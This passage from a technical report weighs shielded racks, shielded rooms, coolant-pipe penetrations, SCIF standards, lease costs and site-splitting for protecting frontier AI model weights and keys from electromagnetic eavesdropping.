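Here *ε* is the relative permittivity of whatever fills the pipe, about 1 for air and 80 for water. An empty pipe 2.5 centimetres across blocks frequencies below about 7 gigahertz. The same pipe filled with water blocks only frequencies below 0.8 gigahertz, less than half the clock speed of many GPUs.

Water-filled tubes would have to be less than a centimetre across to block radio waves at 2 gigahertz. A 200-kilowatt rack needs nearly 5 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. Carrying that much at 2 metres a second takes about 50 tubes in each direction, each 8 millimetres across. Water also absorbs radio waves, especially at higher frequencies, so a long enough metal pipe might be simpler. An engineer would have to take measurements to find out which design works.

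The second problem is electrical isolation. NSA allows one deliberate ground connection between the shield and the building. With that connection removed, the resistance between the shield and the building must be at least 10 million ohms. A metal coolant pipe would fail this test, and a plastic section might fail too, because ordinary water conducts electricity. A plastic section 15 centimetres long and 10 centimetres across, filled with water about as conductive as tap water, has a resistance of roughly 400 ohms. Purer coolant would raise the resistance, but even very pure water would not reach 10 million ohms in a section that size. The lab and its tester should agree in advance whether to drain the pipes for the test, since draining them would remove an electrical connection that exists in normal use.

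### Shielded racks or a shielded room

Most shielded racks on sale suit ordinary servers much better than AI hardware. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) offers up to 100 dB of shielding at 10 gigahertz and fits through a normal doorway on its wheels, but its listed supply is 120 volts at 30 amperes, or 3.6 kilowatts. According to Schulz's *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (2026), AI racks can draw more than 200 kilowatts and are heading towards a megawatt.

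Air cooling cannot make up the difference. The military template assumes air moves through shielded vents, which are metal honeycombs, at about 3 metres a second. Even if the whole front of ETS-Lindgren's rack were one of these vents, air moving at that speed and warming by 15°C would remove only about 70 kilowatts of heat.

Liquid cooling could remove much more heat. ETS-Lindgren (2026) also sells an enclosure, Red Edge, that it says supports liquid cooling without compromising the shielding. Because this is the manufacturer's claim, a buyer should ask how many kilowatts the enclosure can cool and request shielding test results with the pipes connected.

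The advertised attenuation also needs checking. Another 40U rack from ETS-Lindgren (2026) provides up to 80 dB, which is ample by the Air Force standard but short of 100 dB. The aluminium 5260 reaches only 42 dB against magnetic fields at 100 kilohertz, near the switching frequency of many server power supplies. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026) lists 100 dB against the same fields for the company's shielded room.

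A shielded rack also stops protecting its contents whenever a technician opens it, whereas staff in a shielded room can open a rack while the outer door stays shut. Both options use a similar amount of metal. Twenty racks the size of the 5260 have a combined surface of about 190 square metres, and a room 8 metres square and 3 metres high has about 220. But the racks need 40 doors and 20 sets of filters and pipe crossings, any of which can leak. Shielded racks therefore suit a few key servers, while a cluster is better housed in a shielded room.

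The Air Force requires at least 1 metre of controlled area around a shielded room, or 3 metres where the threat is high. The gap lets staff inspect the outside of the shield and prevents a neighbour from drilling straight into the shield through a shared wall. In a suite 10 metres square, a 1-metre gap on every side leaves 64 of the 100 square metres for the shielded room.

The Air Force also bars cryptographic equipment from shielded rooms, probably because the outgoing side of an encryptor would pick up RED signals from the machines around it. A lab could put its network encryptors in the controlled gap and connect them to the room with metal-free fibre. A specialist would need to determine whether a key server counts as cryptographic equipment under this rule.

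The military template for welded rooms covers only rooms under 500 square feet (46 square metres), as does the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026). At 4 square metres per rack, a room that size could hold about 11 AI racks, which would draw over 2 megawatts at 200 kilowatts each. That would be enough to serve a frontier model but not to train one. A shielded hall with hundreds of racks would need a custom design.

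Demountable rooms, which installers bolt together from panels, suit a tenant who may have to leave. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications recommend them for 50 dB of protection over a short service life. A lab on a five-year lease that accepts the Air Force standard could reasonably choose one. A lab that needs the full 100 dB for longer should expect to pay for welded steel or a stronger modular system.

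The SL5 draft specifies shielded racks, so a lab that plans a shielded room instead should ask the task force whether the room would qualify.

### Secure rooms in commercial buildings

Defence contractors already lease SCIF space from commercial landlords, and federal agencies operate SCIFs in buildings they share with private companies, so a landlord, a tenant and an accrediting official can agree on a secure room in a shared building. But these SCIFs are mostly offices, where a few people read documents at ordinary computers. A liquid-cooled AI hall has hundreds of times the power density and many more pipes through the walls.

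Public evidence is much weaker for data centers. Kform, a Virginia company that makes shielded racks for ordinary servers, says hyperscale data centers use them extensively. Even if true, this does not show that anyone has accredited a room for AI hardware beside unknown tenants. A landlord that claims experience with such rooms should be able to name the accrediting agency, give the room's size in square metres and kilowatts, and arrange a conversation with the customer, if secrecy rules allow.

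A room built to SCIF standards also may not provide much radio shielding. In Compliance Magazine compared measurements from two facilities, one designed for NSA 94-106 and one based on an ICD 705 wall. The ICD 705 facility had shielded doors, power filters and treated pipe crossings, which go beyond the usual design, but it still provided at least 55 dB less shielding on average, and up to 80 dB less at the peak. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the wall, since the weaker facility also had windows and its target was only 10 to 30 dB. But its builders had not yet installed the final layer of drywall, which would probably have weakened the shielding further. The foil that designers usually choose for these walls starts to lose effectiveness above about 1.5 gigahertz, which is below the clock speed of many GPUs.

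ICD 705 can accept weaker shielding partly because it often relies on the distance between the SCIF and the edge of the site, and a suite in a shared building may not have that distance.

The government's approval process is still a useful model. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants the accrediting official to see the security plans before anyone designs the room, orders materials or signs contracts. The official can accept a non-standard measure if it protects the room at least as well as the standard one. Whoever approves a private lab's space should follow the same order and have the shielding engineer's report before the lab signs the lease.

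A lab might also take over a former SCIF. The government can re-accredit one that has been out of use for less than a year if its owner has kept it under suitable control. A private lab doesn't need the accreditation, but it should get the construction drawings and test reports, because without them nobody can vouch for the walls' performance.

### Prices and lead times

In a recent deal for very large dedicated space, Fluidstack leased 245 megawatts from Hut 8 for $7 billion. Spread over 15 years, a typical term for such leases, that is about $1.9 million per megawatt a year, or roughly $160 per kilowatt a month. At the same rate, a 2-megawatt suite would cost about $3.8 million a year, but the actual price will probably be higher because landlords usually charge small customers more per kilowatt.

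For most labs, the size of the commitment matters more than the unit price. A 20-megawatt building at the Fluidstack rate would cost about $38 million a year, or $570 million over 15 years. Few labs would commit to that just to keep other tenants away from a dozen racks. A lab that needs 20 megawatts anyway would pay much of that sum for shared space too, so the extra distance from other tenants would add relatively little to its costs.

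Shielding adds costs that a landlord's quote will probably leave out. The shield's price rises roughly with its surface area, and filters, doors and pipe crossings cost extra. The one-metre gap around the shielded room in the 10-metre suite also takes up 36 square metres (about 390 square feet), which would cost $130,000 a year at Equinix's 2009 rent in Chicago. The lab should ask each bidder for one total price per usable kilowatt, including shielding, periodic tests, escorts and the removal of everything at the end.

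A cage or suite is quick to occupy only if the landlord has power to spare, and vacancy rates have been near zero. Building a shielded room adds more delay because the steps have to happen in order. Builders assemble and weld the shield, test the seams, install the filters and pipe crossings, test again, and then cover the walls. The military template recommends a limited retest once the walls are covered, since a contractor may have pierced the shield while finishing the room. Test plans for demountable shields are due at least 30 days before testing begins.

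A lab that expects to need a shielded room within the lease term should have the shell built before the machines arrive, even if it postpones the doors and filters. The shell is hard to build around running racks, so adding it later would mean moving the machines out first, and in a full market there may be nowhere to put them.

### Splitting the work

The most effective way for a lab to divide its equipment is to keep the keys and unencrypted weights in a small, well-protected area and put everything that can work without them elsewhere. The SL5 draft, for example, places research experiments on the wider protected network, outside the Weight Enclaves. Equipment with no network path to protected information can sit in a Black Zone in the same building.

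The accelerators that run a chatbot's model have to be in the protected area, but its website, billing system and most of its databases do not. The servers that hold the master keys can go in a shielded rack in a separate locked room, where six servers drawing 500 watts each would fit within the 3.6-kilowatt supply. This does not protect keys already loaded into the accelerators, so the accelerators still need their own protection.

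Splitting work between protected and ordinary sites fails if only one copy of the weights is protected. If a lab trains a model in a fenced building and serves it from ordinary suites in ten cities, an eavesdropper will target the least protected suite. The lab could serve its most valuable model from one or two protected sites and use the suites for older models or models whose weights are already public. Users far from the protected sites would wait slightly longer for answers.

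Each extra site also takes staff time and slows the movement of models. The SL5 draft calls for two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times. If read literally, this requires 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs per site. The draft also limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave and requires larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media. A lab that updates its model every week would have to send couriers to every serving site each time. For most labs, two protected sites will therefore be more practical than ten.

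The table assumes that the lab has identified its neighbours, dealt with the conductors and kept the right to add shielding.

| Workload | Space | Shielding | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, billing and other ordinary services | Cage | None | No network path to keys or secret weights |
| Models with public weights | Cage or private suite | None | Customers' prompts need no protection from nearby eavesdroppers |
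| Research clusters without secret weights | Private suite or hall | Usually none | Nearby offices and screens get the same scrutiny as the racks |
| Key servers | Locked room in a suite, hall or building | Shielded rack | Only filtered power and metal-free fibre cross the shield |
| Serving a secret model, with criminals and ordinary competitors as the threat | Private suite or hall | None at first | The lease allows a shielded room later |
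| Serving a secret model, with a capable state as the threat | Ground-floor hall or dedicated building | Shielded room | An engineer has tested the finished room with coolant flowing |
| Training a secret model, with a capable state as the threat | Dedicated building | Custom shielding, or shielded racks if they can cool the hardware | The lab controls the electrical rooms and accepts or smooths the power rhythm |
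| A mixture of these, with too little money to protect it all | Hall or building for keys and unencrypted weights, cage or suite for the rest | Shielded room around the weights, shielded rack for the keys | Every site that holds the weights gets the same protection |
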